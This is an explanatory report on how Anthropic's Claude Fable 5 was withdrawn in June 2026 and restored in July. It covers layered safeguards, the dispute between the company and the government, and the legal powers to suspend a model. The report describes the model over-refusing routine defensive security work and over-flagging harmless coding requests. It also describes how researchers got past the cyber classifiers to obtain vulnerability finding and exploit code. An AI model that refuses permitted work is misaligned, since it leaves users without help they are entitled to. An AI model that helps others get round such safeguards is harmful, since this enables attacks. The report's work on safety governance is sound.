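# Who decides when a withdrawn AI model may return to service, and by what standard

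## What does it mean for an AI model to return to service?

A developer that learns of a safety flaw in an AI model already in public use can take the model out of service for some or all users, which is called a withdrawal. Someone must later decide whether the model may return. A decision to let it return, in full or in part, is called a readmission. In 2026, the American company Anthropic took its model Claude Fable 5 offline on 12 June after a US government order and restored it on 1 July. Fable 5 is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic could withdraw it because it is a hosted model, meaning that users access it remotely instead of running their own copies.

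A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it answers a request. When a model is hosted, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. People reach the model through a website or an app, and businesses build it into their own products through a programming interface (an API). Either way, requests go to the servers and only answers come back, so the developer can screen requests, send them to a different model or stop answering altogether. But Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told a British parliamentary committee in October 2026 that although the company could halt a model it controlled, it did not always control models that another firm served, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

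### Safeguards and the ways around them

A withdrawn AI model may return to service with the same weights but different filters, because developers can make a repair in any layer of its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use. Each one fails some of the time, so developers stack several, a practice they call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) sorts safeguards by the stage at which they act. During training, developers remove harmful material from the data or teach the model to decline dangerous requests. Once the model is part of a product, filters and classifiers check its inputs and outputs. After release, monitoring tools help to detect misuse.

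Safety classifiers, which matter most for the Fable 5 case, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those they flag as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets them for cybersecurity. Many requests fall between plainly harmless and plainly dangerous because they could serve attack or defence, such as a request to find security holes in a program. Anthropic deliberately places the boundary on the harmless side of this middle ground, so the classifier also blocks a band of requests that are probably fine. The company calls this band the safety margin. Widening it catches more dangerous requests but also turns away more honest users.

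Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the rules its classifier learns from and retrained the classifier. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in internal testing. A developer can therefore expand or narrow what a classifier blocks, before a withdrawal or after a return.

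A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only answers within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. This difference matters when deciding whether a model can return to service. A developer can train a classifier against a narrow technique and then measure the block rate, the share of attempts with that technique that the safeguards stop. A universal jailbreak puts the safeguards as a whole in doubt, so a high block rate against the one known prompt would offer little reassurance.

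Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Figures from before Fable 5 are consistent with this. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time, though the rate was falling. These figures come from the developers, cover only prompt injection attacks, and do not measure the safeguards on any 2026 model. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that attackers succeeded at a high rate and described progress on worst-case robustness as slow.

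A model that returns to service carries some residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the fix and all other safeguards are in place. How much that risk matters depends partly on uplift, which is how much more the model lets a user do than other available tools already allow. A jailbreak that extracts only what a free program already offers gives an attacker little uplift, but Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. Neither concept sets a limit on acceptable risk. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

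### From finding to readmission

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is the fullest early description of what should happen after a flaw is discovered. It proposes a process adapted from cybersecurity incident response and illustrates it with invented scenarios, so it doesn't record actual practice. The sequence below follows that proposal, with readmission shown as a separate step.

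1. **Report.** A safety finding, which is evidence that a model or its safeguards can fail in a harmful way, reaches someone who can act on it. It may come from the developer's monitoring, from outside researchers, from users or from the press.
2. **Triage.** Staff establish whether the finding is real, a false alarm or harmless activity such as an approved test, and then how severe it is.
3. **Interim restriction.** The developer contains the problem while it looks for a remedy. Closing one user's account may be enough, or it may have to cut access back to a short list of customers.
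4. **Fix.** Engineers retrain the model, add a filter or remove a capability. This can take time.
5. **Verification.** Testers check that the repair works and that it has not caused new faults.
6. **Readmission.** Someone with the authority to do so lets the model back.
7. **Monitoring.** The developer watches the restored model, looks for the root cause and asks why its earlier checks missed the flaw.

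A model can be restricted before triage is finished. The US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 three days after its launch, and Anthropic says it reviewed the report and its evidence with officials over the next two weeks, so much of the triage came after the restriction. There is a case for restricting first when delay could be catastrophic, but users then lose the model before anyone has agreed how serious the flaw is.

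For the sixth step, O'Brien and colleagues want a set process for authorising re-deployment, with extensive testing that ideally involves outside auditors. They want "an extremely high bar" for a model that is demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure, but they do not say how high. If no fix is good enough, they would have the developer retire the model. They also leave open who should have the authority to impose restrictions, although their list of shutdown measures includes a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves the model's return.

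### Four roles, one body or several

Withdrawing a model and returning it to service involves four jobs: finding the flaw, ordering the withdrawal, verifying the fix and readmitting the model. A developer can do all four alone, but then the people who judge the fix are employed by the company that loses money while the model is offline.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and a government order forced the model's withdrawal. Two offices of the US Commerce Department are also relevant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which may require a company to get a federal licence before it gives foreign nationals access to a technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, and its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix.

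Verifying a fix is different from readmitting a model, and a body can be competent to do one without having the power to do the other. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release, but its director, Henry de Zoete, told members of parliament that it does not certify them and "does not say yes or no to any model", as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026, translated here). A favourable test result from such an institute is evidence about the repair but does not authorise the model's return. An office with legal power but no laboratory would have to rely on somebody else's judgement of the repair.

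Returning a model to service can require two decisions. When a government lifts an order that kept a model out of service, the developer must still decide whether to switch it back on and with which safeguards.

### Short of full withdrawal

Switching a model off for everyone is the least targeted measure available. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls it relatively extreme and warns that a careless shutdown could badly disrupt the services that depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues classify the alternatives as limits on who may use the model, how often, for what purposes, and which capabilities they can access.

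Rerouting is the lightest of these measures in daily use. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable Anthropic model, so the user still gets an answer to most harmless questions. Rerouting protects only against help that the weaker model cannot give.

A developer can also keep the model running only for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and the company had offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended. Mythos 5 came back first because the people allowed to use it were known. Vetting requires a way to tell users apart. The June order concerned foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the models for everybody because it had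 no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Attackers can also hijack approved accounts, and in one scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a company shuts out even its trusted customers for fear of this.

The remaining option is to go back to an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the current model available to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the flaw. This fails if the older model has the same flaw, and the developer may then have to withdraw several versions at once.

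Return to service is a matter of degree, because a model can come back with new restrictions. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so users got back a somewhat more restricted product than the one they had lost.

### Weights that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, and then run and modify the model without the developer's oversight. The developer may publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that published weights spread around the world within minutes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that open-weight models cannot be recalled.

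The safeguards built into these models are also weak. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues cite work in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid the effect. External classifiers don't solve this, because a user who runs the model on their own machines can leave them out.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their framework. The decision that matters for these models is the first release, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to test for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before they publish the weights.

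### How readmission differs from a first release

Developers usually release a new model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in sealed-off test environments, use by the company's own employees, and availability to outside customers, with a safety review before each advance. If a review goes badly, the company holds back a model the public has not yet used. When a withdrawn model is considered for return, customers have already built it into their work. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the law firm Steptoe told its readers to avoid letting anything critical depend on a single model. Dependence grows with time in service. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had many dependent users by then. They also warn that contracts promising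 a minimum uptime could push a developer to restore a model that is still unsafe, and they advise writing exceptions into such contracts in advance.

The decision to return a model to service can draw on better evidence than the decision to release it. Testing before release cannot cover every use of a general-purpose model, and some failures appear only when real attackers target the model or it interacts with other software. Once a model has been in service, there are records of what people asked and which safeguards were triggered. A full withdrawal stops new records from being created, while a partial one lets the developer keep learning from the remaining users.

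Those who decide whether a model may return to service also have a particular flaw to check. This gives them a definite target, but it can make the test too narrow. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result for one technique but little evidence about how the model handles others, so a reviewer must choose whether to check only the repair or reassess the whole model's safety.

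Once a flaw is known, testers can check competing products for it. Anthropic did so and found that several less capable models, some of them from other companies, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, keeping one model offline adds little safety, because an attacker can use another. But the result could equally justify restricting the other models too. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards a joint response in which developers warn one another and coordinate their actions. They also note that without one, a company that withdraws its model early may lose customers to less careful rivals.

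## How was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn and restored, and what standard was applied?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order that led to Claude Fable 5's withdrawal on 12 June 2026 and announced the end of that order on 30 June. Anthropic switched the model off and later back on. Officials gave reasons for both decisions but never said in public how well a repair would have to work or how much residual risk they would accept, so the standard they applied is hard to identify.

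### Launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on a Tuesday. In April, it had given an earlier Mythos model to a limited group and warned that wider distribution was too risky because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June. These firms belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyber defence. Everyone else got Fable 5, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described on launch day as a version of Mythos with guardrails against cybersecurity tasks. Both products run on the same underlying model, so only those guardrails kept the public from using the abilities that Anthropic had judged too risky to distribute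 widely.

Anthropic had tested the safeguards heavily. According to SC Media's summary of the system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a model, participants in a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, adds that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test the safeguards before launch. These results suggest that a universal jailbreak was not easy to find. They do not rule out narrower ones, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some.

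Anthropic made the decision to launch Fable 5. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a way for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, but participation was voluntary, so no official had to approve the model. Anthropic and the government still disagree about what the government had agreed to. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it received explicit approval to deploy the model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had warned Anthropic to treat this release as the first test of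 the new executive order.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could get past the models' safeguards. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

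Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in software, which its safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic says that the model identified several and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, to help review the finding. The NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, which prompted the administration to act, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

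Officials pressed Anthropic on Friday 12 June to take Fable 5 down, without success. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an is-informed letter, by which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The paper calls this use of export-control law novel, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn it.

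Anthropic turned this order about foreign nationals into a full withdrawal, and by about 10 p.m. its customers had lost access to Fable 5.

Lutnick's signature shows that he formally made the government's decision, but it is less clear who decided in substance. PBS reported that President Trump agreed with Amazon's concerns before his team imposed the controls. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people the president listened to, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. On that account, Lutnick had less influence than they did.

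### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

The day after the order, Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, posted the administration's case on X (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic disputes this account through unnamed sources and, on the technical points, in its own statements.

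| In dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What officials asked for on 12 June | Sacks: a fix or a withdrawal | A company source, to Axios: withdrawal of both models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| How Anthropic answered | A source familiar with the administration's thinking, to Axios: that it would do nothing, because this was "not a real issue" | A source close to the company, to Fox Business: it never refused to fix anything |
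| What the bypass opened up | Officials, to Fox Business: the full cyber abilities of Mythos | Anthropic: one borderline behaviour, used for routine defensive work |
| How other models compare | An official, to Axios: none surpasses the bar that Mythos set | Anthropic: weaker models reproduce the results |

The first two rows may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand with that deadline was in practice a demand to take the model down. The company could reject that demand and still truthfully say it had never refused a fix. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which fits this reading. But this reading doesn't clear the company of blame. A source familiar with the government's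 thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, and Anthropic was able to pause access, as it showed that same evening.

None of this testimony is strong. Most of the speakers on both sides were anonymous. Sacks spoke under his own name, but he presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, so it was secondhand too.

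The administration may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. According to the White House, it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked this access without any such threat. Semafor then reported that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the June order, and Anthropic replied that officials had not raised it in their talks about the jailbreak. If this suspicion was a major reason for the order, a better filter on Fable 5 could address only part of the government's concern.

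### Did the bypass unlock anything dangerous?

Anthropic's main technical argument is that the bypass gave users no added capability. In the company's own tests, weaker models including its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic announced these results without the underlying data. It also changed its description of the Amazon report. On 12 June it mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, but on 30 June it also mentioned the exploit code.

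Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and once advised on an international export-control agreement, read research on the bypass. She told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that the researchers had asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers needed several manual steps to get scripts that tested whether a repair worked. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote, because defenders do this work every day. Dozens of specialists signed an open letter arguing that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. This support is some evidence for Anthropic's position, but Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the research, and she had no equivalent access to whatever the NSA had seen.

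Officials were not persuaded and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. There is a reasonable argument for their position even if Anthropic's comparison is accurate. A gap that lets a harmless request through might also let a harmful one through, and Fable 5's safeguards restrict access to far more capability than Haiku's do. Comparing what the models produced in one exercise does not show whether the same technique would also work for the most dangerous tasks, so testers would have to check that separately.

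Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The NSA apparently thought that the guardrails could be removed, but only unnamed sources describe its view. The disagreement matters for the return as well as the withdrawal, because there was little to repair if Anthropic is right, while a repair aimed at one technique would leave most of the problem in place if the NSA is right.

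### Talks, and a letter from Congress

Shivaram reports in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* that Commerce Department officials met Anthropic in Washington on 15 June. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with the company, and the two sides then talked daily. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this helped to reduce friction. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

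Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but they did not explain publicly what that would require. Sacks had said the condition was a patch for the jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, the decision might depend on a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." This remark suggests that people close to the decision had not agreed on a technical test, although one anonymous remark is poor evidence of policy.

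Four members of the House of Representatives, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked for the specific criteria by which the department would rescind the licence requirement, restore public access or grant a licence, how long each decision would take, and who in the administration would make it (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to remedy the problem before the order, and whether the department had judged all models against the same standard.

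The members asked for a reply by 26 June. Press reports on the models' return do not mention one, although the department may have answered privately, since the members had offered a classified meeting. The criteria were unclear even to Obernolte, who had co-drafted a federal AI bill.

### Mythos 5 returns to listed organisations on 26 June

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He listed the partners in an annex and exempted their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the partners included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5.

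Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means that a controlled item reaches a user or use the rules forbid. Lutnick also noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what these would involve. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

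Lutnick's finding about safeguards is hard to connect with the flaw that had caused the alarm. The Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters on Fable 5, and a better filter there would not have made Mythos 5 safer. Lutnick probably relied on the vetting of users and on Anthropic's promises, but that is an inference. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns, as did Wingrove and Metz.

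### Fable 5 returns on 1 July

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He based the decision on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, as he put it on X. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* also quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This was a bigger claim than he had made on 12 June, when he required a licence for exports, because it described his department's work as approving a product.

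*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick attached conditions to the readmission in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if the company broke its commitments.

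Lutnick explained on 12 June how Anthropic should apply for a licence, but that procedure does not appear to have been used. In both later decisions, he allowed the models to return by removing the licence requirement instead of granting a licence, and he had set out no procedure for doing that.

It was then up to Anthropic to decide whether to switch Fable 5 back on, and it restored the model to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after withdrawing it. Anthropic started with its own website, apps and programming interface, and promised to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible. It also added the new safety classifier, which it had trained while working closely with the government.

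### What CAISI found

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the only judgement of the repair attributed to a body outside the company and its partners, and no statement from CAISI itself has come to light. Anthropic did not say what the researchers had tried, how long they had spent, or whether they had looked beyond the Amazon technique.

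CAISI may not have been free to speak. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

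Even if Anthropic reported CAISI's verdict accurately, the verdict does little to explain the government's decisions. CAISI's researchers apparently also thought well of the old safeguards, which were in place when Lutnick issued his order. A verdict that applies equally to the model he restricted and the model he readmitted cannot be why he treated them differently. Perhaps CAISI saw a clear improvement that Anthropic left out, or perhaps other officials set the verdict aside. Transformer leans towards the second explanation. It found that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seemed to have had little influence.

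### No threshold stated in advance

Neither officials nor Anthropic has published a threshold for readmitting Fable 5. Such a threshold would let a developer know, before it starts on the repair, what result will be good enough.

Lutnick's phrase "appropriate safeguards" gives no test for whether safeguards are appropriate. "Diversion risks" is a little more informative because it identifies a particular harm. According to Mayer Brown, one of the rules Lutnick cited lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The word "unacceptable" implies that some level of risk is acceptable. In the passages of his letters that reporters have quoted, Lutnick did not say what that level was, how his department had measured the risk on 12 June, or how far it had fallen by 30 June.

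The commitments describe how Anthropic will behave after the model returns, and a company could keep all of them while running a model with weak safeguards. They are still useful because they should bring the next flaw to the government's attention sooner. Lutnick's power to reimpose the controls gives the company a reason to keep its promises, but the phrase "should circumstances change" doesn't specify which changes would be enough.

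The only number in the case is the new classifier's block rate of over 99% on the Amazon technique. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company measured the rate itself, and its announcement does not say how many attempts were tested. The rate alone does not show how well the classifier would stop an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic published the figure on the day the controls ended, and nobody had set a target beforehand. There is no way to tell whether 95% would have been enough, or whether officials gave the figure any weight. Lutnick did not mention it in his posts or in the reported parts of his letters.

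The repair also caused more coding requests to be wrongly flagged, and Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. A developer can raise the block rate by widening the safety margin, so a standard based only on blocked attacks would favor a model that refused most security work. Fable 5 was already close to that point. CyberScoop reported that security workers had joked on launch day about its refusal to do basic defensive tasks.

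Officials mentioned two other tests in June, but neither explains the return. The first, Sacks's condition that Anthropic patch the jailbreak, comes closest to a criterion. But he did not say how complete the patch had to be, and Mythos 5 came back without one. The second, "the bar that Mythos set", was an official's description to Axios of how capable a model must be before the government takes an interest in it. Fable 5 had the same underlying model on 1 July as on 12 June, so its position relative to that bar had not changed.

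Anthropic's own standard compared Fable 5 with models already on the market. The company argued that its safeguards reduced Fable 5's risks to about the same level, and that a narrow jailbreak should not trigger a recall. It wrote that if governments recalled models on such grounds, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. This is a fair warning about consistency, since every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. But the standard is less helpful for deciding when a withdrawn model may return, because it implies that Fable 5 should never have gone offline. The company conceded that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a severity scale.

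The government could have had a threshold and kept it secret, and there may be good reasons not to tell attackers exactly how much protection is enough. Senator Budd's letter describes a classified process, which the June executive order had just commissioned, for measuring models' cyber abilities and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". But agencies had until August to implement that order, and a measure of capability would not settle whether a repair was adequate. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the administration by pointing out that it had addressed its concerns in just two weeks. Writing a general rule first would probably have kept Fable 5 offline for longer.

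### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. His written statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), did not mention Fable 5, but members asked him about it, and S&P Global (2026) reported his answers.

Kessler said the June order did not go through interagency review. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Lutnick had presented the approval of Fable 5's return as a way to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government", so it is odd that his department could restrict the model without asking the others.

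Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, which he attributed to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done this analysis itself, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. Transformer, however, found that CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision. Both accounts can be true only if CAISI supplied an assessment and others decided what to do with it. In that case, CAISI understood the safeguards but did not set the standard, and the officials who set it have not explained how they used CAISI's work.

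He did not give the criteria that the four House members had asked for in June. When asked whether the administration would establish public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He presented the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards such standards, in effect admitting that the government had acted before it had them.

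Members of both parties were uneasy. Among the Democrats, Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, Gregory Meeks complained that the government now issues major policies in private letters to single companies, and Ami Bera doubted that it could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On this view, the 12 June order also served as a warning to developers who might ignore the voluntary process.

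### Changes after the return

Anthropic kept adjusting Fable 5's safeguards after 1 July. It had promised to refine the new cyber classifier over the following weeks so that it would block fewer legitimate requests. In a later post, Anthropic said it trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, ranging from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and does not intend to block all security work. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks and set out to create a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

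The best-documented change was the narrower biology classifier, which Anthropic announced on 7 August. Questions it still flags go to the newer Opus 5. The change was unrelated to the Amazon report, but it shows that Anthropic controlled the safeguards once the model was back. The company says it consulted internal and external experts about the new rules, and it does not mention any government approval. In June it had offered to share with the government new safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks, but that offer does not obviously cover loosening a safeguard for users' convenience.

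On 1 September Anthropic released an upgraded model, Fable 5.1, with adjusted safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company limited the matching Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

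## What legal powers do governments have to suspend a model and let it back?

The governments that have pushed AI services offline did so with laws written for other purposes. The US Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. Italy's data-protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT in 2023, and South Korea's privacy regulator did the same with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Legislators have since passed laws specifically about AI models. The European Union's AI Act includes the power to stop a model, but the frontier-model laws of California and New York do not.

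| Power | Who may suspend, on what finding | Who may readmit, by what test | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | Commerce Department: "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department: no stated test | None for lifting the letter; 90 days for a licence application | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| US voluntary framework (August 2026) | Nobody | Nobody | Up to 30 days' early access before release | None |
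| California and New York frontier laws | Nobody | Nobody | Only for reporting incidents | Does not arise |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission: that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No separate procedure; the Commission may accept binding commitments | None fixed | EU courts |
| Italian use of EU privacy law | Data-protection authority: unlawful use of personal data | The same authority: a published list of conditions | Set case by case | Italian courts |
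| South Korean privacy law, as used on DeepSeek | The regulator recommended and the company agreed | The company, after the regulator's findings: compliance with privacy law | 10 days to accept the findings, 60 to report back | The company may decline a recommendation |

### The two provisions behind the Fable 5 order

Most US export controls work through public lists, where an exporter can look up its product and destination to see whether it needs a licence. An is-informed letter bypasses these lists. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS sends such letters in confidence. Other companies learn of the new rule only if somebody publishes the letter, as Bloomberg did with Lutnick's on 16 June.

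Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under that act, covers "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence. It applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

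Neither provision fits the order well. A neighbouring paragraph of section 4817 requires an interagency and public-notice process. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether he had followed it before treating the two models as an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo). In his July testimony, Kessler conceded that the order had gone through no interagency review, but he was defending the way BIS sends is-informed letters in general and did not say whether the statute's process applied.

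The problem with the regulation is that it concerns military intelligence in named countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds. Lutnick could have issued a narrower order restricting exports to the listed countries, but Anthropic might have had to switch the model off anyway because it could not tell its users' nationalities apart.

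Even if the control ought to end once the risk of diversion is acceptable, nobody has to make that finding by a set date. BIS's regulations require the department to resolve a licence application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days, but no such deadline applies to the letter itself. A developer that wants the whole restriction lifted has to persuade the department to change its mind.

Export-control decisions are also difficult to appeal. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down an arbitrary decision, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from such review. A company may still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. It is therefore easier to get a court to consider a claim that Commerce had no power over Fable 5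 than a claim that it demanded too much of the repair.

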